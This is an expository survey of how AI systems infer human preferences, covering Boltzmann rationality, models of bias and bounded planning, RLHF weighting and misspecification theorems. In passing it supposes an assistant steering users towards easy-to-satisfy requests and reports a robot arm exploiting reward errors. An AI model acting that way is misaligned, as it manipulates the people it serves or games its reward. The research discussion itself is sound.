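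Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in one country should be enough to decide the choice, but it may not be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind. A Boltzmann model can't represent such preferences. If the person chooses each country half the time, the model assigns the two equal value.

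Reward functions also have trouble with wishes that extend over time. A sum of rewards for separate steps can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each state records that the person made one. A utility function over entire histories could express it, but then even more functions would fit the same behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, one utility function that fits assigns a value of 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other.

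A system could instead keep a separate score for each value and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri objects that the system must eventually act, and that choosing an option requires hidden weights, an arbitrary pick or a human decision each time. The objection is weaker when such choices are rare, since the system could then leave them to the person.

Berlin's view is a serious objection to the idea of one true reward function, but a much weaker objection to a reward function that is useful as a local model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people are usually willing to trade off their values in narrow settings, such as quality against cost when buying groceries or time against comfort when planning a trip. A reward function for one such setting can be a good approximation even if no function covers a person's whole life. Spizzirri likewise accepts that a fixed specification is often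 adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision.

Combining many local models can bring the problem back. Suppose an assistant has a different reward function for each kind of request and tries to maximise their total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it would have an incentive to steer the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

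## The assumption of nearly rational choice

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a person chose something because they wanted it or by mistake, so a system that infers what people want has to assume something about how they make mistakes. Most systems assume Boltzmann rationality, which is convenient and often adequate but treats every mistake as random.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is older than machine learning. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom which implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If someone chooses tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu should leave that ratio alone. Each option $o$ then has a positive desirability $v(o)$, and people choose options in proportion to it:

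$$P(o) = \frac{v(o)}{\sum_{o'} v(o')}$$

The axiom doesn't specify how desirability depends on reward. Setting $v(o) = e^{\beta R(o)}$, where $R(o)$ is the option's reward, turns Luce's rule into the Boltzmann formula.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same form by another route in *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (2008). In a simplified version of their argument, an observer knows only the average reward that a person obtains. Many probability distributions over the options give that average, and the observer picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, so as to assume nothing else. Maximising $-\sum_o p(o) \log p(o)$ while holding the average reward and the total probability fixed gives, for every option,

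$$-\log p(o) - 1 + \beta R(o) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p(o) \propto e^{\beta R(o)}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the multipliers that enforce the two constraints. The derivation justifies the formula as a cautious guess for an observer who knows nothing else about the person, but psychologists do know other things about people. The derivation is also not evidence that people choose this way.

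*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) reports that several research groups settled on the formula for nearly rational choice at about the same time, for different reasons. The formula has lasted partly because it has a single parameter and, as Jeon and colleagues showed, covers every common type of feedback. It also needs little data because it can make predictions in places where nobody has yet acted, unlike a model trained to imitate people.

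### Duplicate options

Luce's axiom fails when options resemble each other, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose two equally good routes lead round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes become available on the right, almost identical to the one already there, each of the four gets 0.25, so the probability of going left halves although the left route is unchanged.

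Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that robots face this problem constantly. An arm's possible movements form a continuum, so almost every movement has near copies, and some have many more than others. This distorts inference as well as prediction. If a person demonstrates a movement with many good near copies, the copies enlarge the formula's denominator and make the demonstration look improbable even under the true reward function, so the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a demonstration with few near copies.

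Their repair divides the weight of each trajectory by the number of others like it:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi, \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi}$$

The function $s(\xi, \bar\xi)$ measures how similar two trajectories are in features such as their distance from an obstacle. If there are three identical routes on the right, each counts as a third of one route, so the left route keeps its probability of 0.5.

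To test the model, Bobu and colleagues asked people online to choose a route across a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A different group chose between one route on the left and three on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicts from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% did. This differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, the second group had only 37 people, so a moderate effect of duplicates remains possible.

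The benefit for inference is less certain. In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the simulated person followed that model. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative movements. From one demonstration and a small sample, LESS usually gave more consistent estimates. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy.

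### Why bias is different from noise

LESS still treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a dessert gives a person 3 units of pleasure now and causes 4 units of discomfort later, so its true value to them is −1. When choosing, they give the later discomfort half its weight, so the dessert seems worth $3 - 2 = +1$. With $\beta = 1$, they take it with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.73$.

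An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ and no bias expects a person to take a dessert of value $v$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-v})$. The only value that gives 73% is +1, so the observer gets the sign wrong. More data make the observer more confident in this error. If the observer considers just two hypotheses, +1 and −1, each dessert taken multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by 2.7 and each refusal divides them by 2.7. Seven desserts in ten evenings give odds of 55 to 1 for the wrong value, and 73 in a hundred evenings give odds of about $10^{20}$ to 1.

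Random noise doesn't cause such a lasting error. An unbiased person with $\beta = 1$ takes the same dessert on 27% of evenings. A single evening may mislead the observer, but over a long record the observer's estimate approaches the true value of −1. The observer also can't correct for bias by assuming that the person is noisier. Under any positive $\beta$, someone who takes the dessert more than half the time must value it above zero, and an observer who assumes $\beta = 0.1$ would infer a value of +10.

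An observer who knows about the bias can infer both the pleasure and the cost if the person sometimes has to order a day ahead. From choices at the table, the observer learns only that the pleasure minus half the cost equals 1, which would also fit a pleasure of 1 and no cost. When the person orders ahead, pleasure and cost both lie in the future, so both count half and the dessert seems worth $(3-4)/2 = -0.5$. The person then orders it 38% of the time. The observer can combine this frequency with the one at the table to get a pleasure of 3 and a cost of 4.

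The bias even helps, because it lets an assistant infer the dessert's pleasure and cost separately. An unbiased person would value the dessert at −1 on both occasions, so their choices would reveal only the difference between the two. Knowing both amounts, the assistant can work out that a dessert with the same pleasure and half the cost would be worth having.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a reward function than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the observer models the irrationality correctly. In one example, a person stands near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist underrates the danger and heads for the larger reward. Behaviour is informative to the extent that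 it varies with the reward function, as measured by mutual information, and some biases increase this variation.

This condition is hard to meet because we aren't given a description of real people's biases. The replacements for the Boltzmann model differ mainly in the source of that description.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Psychology is one source for models of imperfectly rational people. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds a human model from two well-known departures from rationality, false beliefs and time inconsistency. A time-inconsistent person makes plans and later abandons them. In the model, an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, a rule called hyperbolic discounting. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, the person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, which has a discounted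 value of 55. But they prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, because the discounted values are 3.44 and 3.23. After 30 days, they change their mind and take the 100 dollars.

How people respond to temptation depends on whether they foresee it. Suppose someone wants to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop. A naive person doesn't foresee the temptation, takes the shortest way and ends up in the doughnut shop. A sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route. Under a standard model, both walks look like errors, because neither is an efficient way to reach the place where the person eats.

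The system jointly infers the value of each restaurant, the person's beliefs about which ones are open, the discount rate $k$, the amount of noise, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or consistent. The detour then has several possible explanations. The person may be avoiding doughnuts, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Both explanations remain in the posterior, each implying different preferences.

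In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the longer route. The model gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café. They count this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

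Two other experiments support the model better. When 120 participants knew that the person had accurate beliefs and usually preferred the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both walks. When other participants wrote their own explanations without this background, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation lower. These results show that people explain behaviour in roughly the model's terms, but the experiments couldn't test whether the explanations were right because the walkers were drawings with no real intentions.

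### Plans that fail

People also make mistakes because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) places the randomness in the planning instead of the action. In its model, a person searches for a plan for a randomly drawn number of mental steps, carries out the most promising partial plan found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

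Modelling people as planning only a limited number of steps ahead lets an observer recognise a goal that the person never reaches. In one puzzle, a person wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The person uses their only key on the first door, without realising that they need to collect two more keys, and gets stuck. Under the Boltzmann formula, someone who wanted the gem would hardly ever make such a damaging move, so the failure is evidence that they wanted something else. Under the planning model, the failure is an ordinary result of not looking far enough ahead. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), an algorithm that uses this model, still identified the blue gem as the goal.

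The algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the person's actions reach its end. It therefore never has to solve the whole puzzle for every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with two Boltzmann observers. One sampled states at random when working out the best actions, and the other had an unfair advantage, because it knew in advance which states the person would visit. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the person's steps:

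| Task | Goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than chance on the second and fourth tasks because its planning calculation hadn't converged. So the table is mostly evidence that SIPS saves computation. On the gem task, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, while the ordinary Boltzmann observer took 154.

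Comparisons with human judgement are more informative about the human model. Eight people watched ten recordings from the gem task, six of which showed detours or failures, and guessed the goal as the action unfolded. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the better-informed Boltzmann observer. When the person turned back to fetch another key, the Boltzmann observer kept its earlier guess because it treats undoing one's own steps as plausible noise. SIPS also ranked the right goal first in 79% of gem problems and 73% of block problems when real people supplied the actions, though only five people took part.

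### Habits

The standard Boltzmann model treats a person's choice of route to work each day as independent, even if the person makes the same mistake every day by taking a slightly worse route. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone with three routes who has taken route A on four days, although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows that the person only wants to get to the office, the model predicts route B for the fifth day with the same confidence as before. If the observer doesn't know the goal, the model has to attribute the pattern to a preference for route A.

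Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. The person draws a policy once and then keeps it, so past actions help to predict future ones. As an illustration, suppose a person has a 20% chance of settling on route A and an 80% chance of settling on route B, and departs from the habit one day in ten. The chance of seeing route A on any given day is 26%. After one day on route A, the probability that A is the habit rises to 69%, and after four days to 99.9%. The predicted chance of route A on the fifth day is then 90%.

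There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input. Each vector produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. A second network learns from thousands of simulated runs to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together in a cramped kitchen. In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model was no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate human players, though it had no human training data and adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. It also worked better for training a robot to cooperate, at least when the robot played with a simulated human.

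These tests showed better prediction of the players' behavior, but they didn't test inference of rewards because the players' goal was already known. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better prediction to lead to better inference. Their negative result is more direct evidence about inference, because if a model of human behavior can't explain what people do when their goal is known, there's little reason to trust the goals it infers.

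In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) go further and drop the reward function. They assume that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. A language model writes many short programs that could explain a person's actions so far, and the researchers use Bayes' rule to weight each program by how well it predicts each action, with a small allowance for error. In simulated grids and households, their method predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, and it predicted human players about as well as other people did. But a script only describes what someone will do next, so an assistant can't learn from it what the person would prefer if a better way existed.

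### Fitting β to the feedback

A more modest change is to keep the Boltzmann model but measure $\beta$. Designers often set it to 1 for every type of feedback, although steering a robot arm is harder than saying which of two movements looks better. Ghosal and colleagues give people a known reward function to aim for, record their feedback, and choose the $\beta$ that makes this feedback most likely. They then use this value to infer unknown rewards from the same type of feedback.

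In simulated grids with 1,000 candidate reward functions, the fitted $\beta$ did about as well as the true one. It did much better than $\beta = 1$ when the simulated people were noisier than $\beta = 1$ implies. Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it, as Bajgar and colleagues also found. If someone picks an option 2 points worse than the best one, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most $e^{-2\beta}$. This bound is 0.14 when the observer assumes $\beta = 1$ and 0.00005 when it assumes $\beta = 5$, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function.

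Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that underestimating $\beta$ is harmless when the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward function still fits best. Their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With the denominator included, a candidate reward function that exaggerates how much better the chosen options are can fit the person's choices better than the true one. The experiments, though not the theorem, support the practical advice to guess $\beta$ low.

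The next test used people whose mistakes weren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases: myopia, which gives too little weight to the future; a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment; and optimism. An optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes:

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\left(\tau\left(r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right)\right)$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\tau$ is the strength of the bias. Fitting $\beta$ reduced the loss for the first two biases, but a large gap often remained between the fitted model and one that knew the bias. It gave no improvement for optimism. The best-fitting $\beta$ for a myopic person was much the same whatever the person wanted, so a value measured on one task carried over to others. For an optimist it changed with the reward function.

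The best type of feedback to request also depends on $\beta$. A demonstration can be more informative than a comparison because the demonstrator chooses among many more possibilities, but in the simulations this was true only for fairly rational people. A very noisy person will often demonstrate something uninformative, whereas a well-chosen comparison contains only informative options. In a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, fitting $\beta$ helped with demonstrations and made little difference to comparisons. It helped most when the system chose which type of feedback to request.

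### Giving suspect judgements less weight

Even within one type of feedback, some judgements deserve more trust than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate $\beta$ for every comparison used to train a reward model. One example is a famous question about Linda, an outspoken woman who was active in protest movements as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

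A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the person's choice. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, for instance, a choice with $D = 0.9$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.02 and a choice with $D = 0.1$ gets 0.98. The judge looks at the answer the person chose and not only at the question, so someone who answers the Linda question correctly keeps full weight. This doesn't reverse the bias, as the correct model of the dessert eater does. It makes the system ignore what the person does when tempted and rely on the rest.

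To test the method, Horter and colleagues simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained reward models on these preferences and used the reward models to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before this training, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time on a set of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Training with a fixed $\beta$ reduced this to about 1.7%, because the model learned the preference for biased answers found in most of the data. Training with the adjusted $\beta$ instead raised it to 67.6%.

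The gain in accuracy depends on how often the judge recognises the bias. For 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For four biases that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The method also used some correct answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic errors, and they chose $k$ and $\theta$ on labelled questions.

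Most of these questions have an answer that anyone would accept on reflection, but preferences often don't. A judge that discounts someone's stated choice may therefore be overruling a real wish. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and reply that they intervene only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is stronger for the Linda question than for the dessert, where a person might sincerely say the evening was worth the discomfort.

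### Learning the biases from data

If nobody can list all the ways people err, a system might learn them from tasks where the person's goal is known, such as chess. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with various biases. The network takes a reward function and predicts how a person with those rewards would behave. To infer an unknown reward function, the system adjusts its guess until the network's prediction matches what the person did.

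Learning how a person plans could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less well than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this approximation was much larger than the gain from learning. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning with what is already known about human biases.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by training a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planning behind it. For each training task, the network receives recordings of someone's behaviour and a sample of states with their true rewards. It learns to predict the reward of any state from the recordings.

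This can work for a good Bayesian reason. A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average of the rewards that went with a given behaviour in training. This average is the posterior mean. The mix of training tasks serves as the prior, and the recorded people serve as the human model. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the posterior mean maximises expected reward. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches this optimum as the data grow, if the network is flexible enough, training finds the best fit, and the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

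The behaviour doesn't even have to be an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to learn to pick up an object and put it down at a goal from recordings that showed only gestures towards the goal. On a scale where 1 means the object reaches the goal and 0 means no progress, a policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. On the grid tasks from the study by Shah and colleagues, the direct method did at least as well as learning the planner, whichever bias was simulated.

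However, it needs a lot of supervision. The gesture experiment used 1,280 training tasks, with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states for each. In a related experiment with misleading demonstrations, the score on the picking task fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when Schwarzer and colleagues used only 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. The inferred rewards could also be wrong in regions that the labelled states didn't cover, and the arm sometimes exploited these errors.

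Although a simulator can supply thousands of true rewards, we have no such labels for what people want from their careers or friendships, because that is what the system is trying to find out. The method also outputs only the posterior mean, with no measure of uncertainty.

### People who are still learning what they like

All of these models assume that the person already knows their own preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a viewer who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system will misread the early choices if it assumes the viewer already knew this.

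They analyse two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss from not always having chosen the best action shrinks towards zero over time. A Boltzmann learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. The observer sees only the choices. For each kind of learner, the question is whether the observer's average error must also shrink towards zero:

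| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | possible | conjectured |
| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann-rational person would choose | impossible | conjectured |
| The whole reward function | impossible | possible |

The observer can recover a no-regret learner's best action by guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best one. The observer's total loss then exceeds the learner's by at most the loss from one bad choice. A viewer who watches only thrillers is enough to prove the impossibility results. This viewer has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. The choices are the same in both cases, so no method can tell the two reward functions apart.

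As with noisy comparisons, a Boltzmann learner's mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are. If $p(a)$ is the share of choices that went to action $a$, the observer estimates

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\right)$$

up to a constant, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With $\beta = 1$, a viewer who picks thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30% of the time values a thriller 0.69 more than a comedy. The early, uninformed choices distort the shares, but they count for less and less as later choices accumulate. The observer has to know $\beta$ and wait until the person has tried everything at least once, and the guarantee weakens if the person hardly ever chooses some of the options.

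The conjectured entries in the table are closer to settled than they look, at least when there is only one state. If no estimated reward is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the action that looks best is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the true best, so the result for the whole reward function already gives a bound for the best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a stronger bound, which wouldn't weaken when some options are rare.

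These results are theorems about idealised learners, with no experiments on people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that even their Boltzmann learner eventually estimates every reward perfectly, which real people with limited time and attention never do. For example, a viewer who settles on thrillers after two bad comedies may never find out that they would have loved a third comedy.

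## When the model of the human is wrong

Real people fit none of these human models exactly. Bayes' rule still returns a posterior, because it only compares hypotheses with one another. Even if every hypothesis is false, their probabilities add up to 1, and more data still concentrate the probability on a few of them.

### Where the posterior goes

Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from actual behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a person chooses option $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and a hypothesis predicts probability $q(x)$, the divergence is

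$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero if the prediction matches the behaviour and positive otherwise. It is large when the hypothesis gives almost no probability to something that happens often.

Each observation $x$ multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by $q_1(x)/q_2(x)$. Averaged over what the person really does, the logarithm of this factor is

$$\sum_x p(x) \log \frac{q_1(x)}{q_2(x)} = D(p \,\|\, q_2) - D(p \,\|\, q_1)$$

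so the odds shift steadily towards the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under mild conditions, the posterior gathers on the hypotheses closest to the truth in this sense, even if none of them is true.

The closest hypothesis can have the wrong goal even when the true goal is among the candidates and the system's only mistake is the value of $\beta$. In the earlier example of a fork, someone with $\beta = 1$ who wants goal A, which is on the left, goes left 88% of the time. If the system assumes $\beta = 5$, it expects a person who wants A to go right only once in 22,000 steps, so the real person's slips count heavily against A. The divergence is 0.83 for A and 0.33 for C, the goal that both paths reach equally well. After 88 steps to the left and 12 to the right, the odds are about $10^{22}$ to 1 in favour of C.

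A narrow posterior is not evidence that it is correct. If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the odds between them drift at random, so the system may be almost certain of one for a long time and later almost certain of the other.

In the fork example, the designer could notice the problem by checking the predictions, because someone who wants C should go left only half the time. The same check would not reveal the problem with the dessert eater from the last section, because the wrong value predicts their choices exactly, with zero divergence.

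### Which errors a human model tolerates

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so designers need to know how much of the error they have to remove. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors the common human models tolerate. They assume that the system has unlimited data and chooses a reward function that, under its human model, exactly reproduces the observed policy. A model tolerates an error if the inferred reward function is still guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, to rank all policies in the same order.

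| Human model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | a wrong β | any, if the person still takes the best action most often in every state |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong weight on varied choices | no simple description |

The third model describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Much of the appeal of Boltzmann rationality comes from the result in the middle row. The system infers the highest Q-value for whichever action the person takes most often, so it finds the right optimal policy as long as that action is the best one, even if the other frequencies don't follow the formula. The dessert eater breaks this condition by taking the dessert more often than not.

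An error in $\beta$ (which Skalse and Abate call the temperature parameter) is harmless in this analysis because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If the system assumes $\beta = 5$ for a person with $\beta = 1$, it infers rewards one fifth of their true size, which doesn't change the ranking. The system at the fork couldn't rescale the reward because its hypothesis space contained goal A only at full size. With a version of A worth 0.4 instead of 2, it would have predicted the 88% exactly. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the earlier experiments in which overestimating $\beta$ did harm.

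Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even tiny errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. In 2023 they had supposed that small errors of these kinds would do little damage, but left the question open. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart.

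If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the system can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. Suppose a commuter can walk straight to work, for a reward of 0, or go via a café, for a reward of 1 on the first leg and 0 on the second. The commuter discounts by 0.9 per leg and tends to choose the café. An observer who assumes 0.88 might infer rewards of 89 for the first leg and −100 for the second, since $89 - 0.88 \times 100 = 1$. A machine that plans with these rewards and the correct discount factor gets $89 - 0.9 \times 100 = -1$ and avoids the café. If the observer had assumed 0.9, every reward function that fitted the commuter's behaviour would have favoured the café.

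The result is a worst case. An error of 0.02 reverses the preference only if the system infers rewards more than fifty times as large as the difference they explain. For an error of 0.002, the rewards must be more than five hundred times as large. A prior that makes such nearly cancelling rewards improbable removes much of the danger. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions might preserve some guarantees, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function. They also point out that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary fairly widely, so errors in this parameter are likely to be more than tiny.

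The same problem arises when the observer is wrong about transition probabilities. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, someone moves on a slippery grid where a step to the right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose this person dislikes moving straight right (a reward of −1) but likes both diagonals (a reward of 2 each). A step to the right then has an average reward of 1, so the person often steps right. An observer who believes that nobody ever slips concludes that the person likes moving straight right. On a floor with good grip, a machine acting on this conclusion moves straight right, which the person dislikes. The theorem again covers errors of any size, even in a single transition.

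A further theorem shows that small changes in the observed behaviour, whatever their cause, can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. With $\beta = 1$, someone who values tea 0.001 above coffee chooses it 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequencies is enough to confuse the two, yet the distance between their reward functions is 1. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour. However, the distance measure overstates the problem because it ignores scale. It treats reversing a near-indifference as the greatest possible error, although the tea drinker would lose only 0.001 per cup by being given coffee.

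### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a more accurate model of the human leads to more accurate inferences. They describe what a person wants with a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a goal. The system chooses the parameters that make the observed behaviour most likely under its model of the human. Hong and colleagues compare the squared error in those parameters with the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the policy the model assumes.

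Their first theorem is discouraging. It covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any data set and any limit on the divergence, however small. In every such case, there is a possible person who stays within the limit in every state and for every value of the parameters, but whose parameters the system infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

A simplified version of their example shows how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and someone with a $\theta$ near 0 prefers low numbers. The system sees the person pick 0.9 and infers a high $\theta$. But suppose people with a $\theta$ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. Picking 0.9 is then evidence of a $\theta$ near 0. If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide, such a person picks a number from it about once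 in a million choices, and the divergence between the real and assumed policies is only about 0.00002.

The data set is "likely" only in the sense that no other single number has a higher probability density. Nearly all of this person's choices fall elsewhere. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial, since it places the bias at exactly the actions in the data, and they don't expect it to occur in practice.

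Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. As a reward parameter increases, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $c$. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. The expected squared error then satisfies

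$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the real and assumed policies at the true parameters, and $D$ is averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from Berk's result that the inferred parameters are those with the smallest divergence from the person's behaviour. The true parameters have divergence $D$, so they fit worse than the inferred ones by at most $D$. Log-concavity means they also fit worse by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$, so this quantity can't exceed $D$. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires a human model with a quarter of the divergence.

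Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about transitions can cause. These bounds are linear in the size of the mistake but can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 9.1, whereas a model that guesses at random has a divergence of only 1.6 from a person who always takes the same action.

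In experiments, small differences between the modeled and actual human behavior came with small errors in what the system inferred. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a goal of unknown value or settle for a closer one worth 1. There was lava on the way, and each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance, and others gave too little weight to the future. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the system had to infer the landing pad's location from players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

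Ten people played the landing game. They tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this network, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the test used an easy kind of improvement, since each step mixed in more of the true policy. A researcher who corrects one bias and leaves another in place may not bring the model steadily closer to the true policy.

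### What separates the two results

The theorems do not contradict each other. In the café example, changing the two legs from 1 and 0 to 89 and −100 doesn't change the observer's predictions. The fit doesn't worsen in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the data identify the parameters, and in their experiments only one number was unknown. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every transition and consider the worst reward function that fits, whereas Hong and colleagues bound an average.

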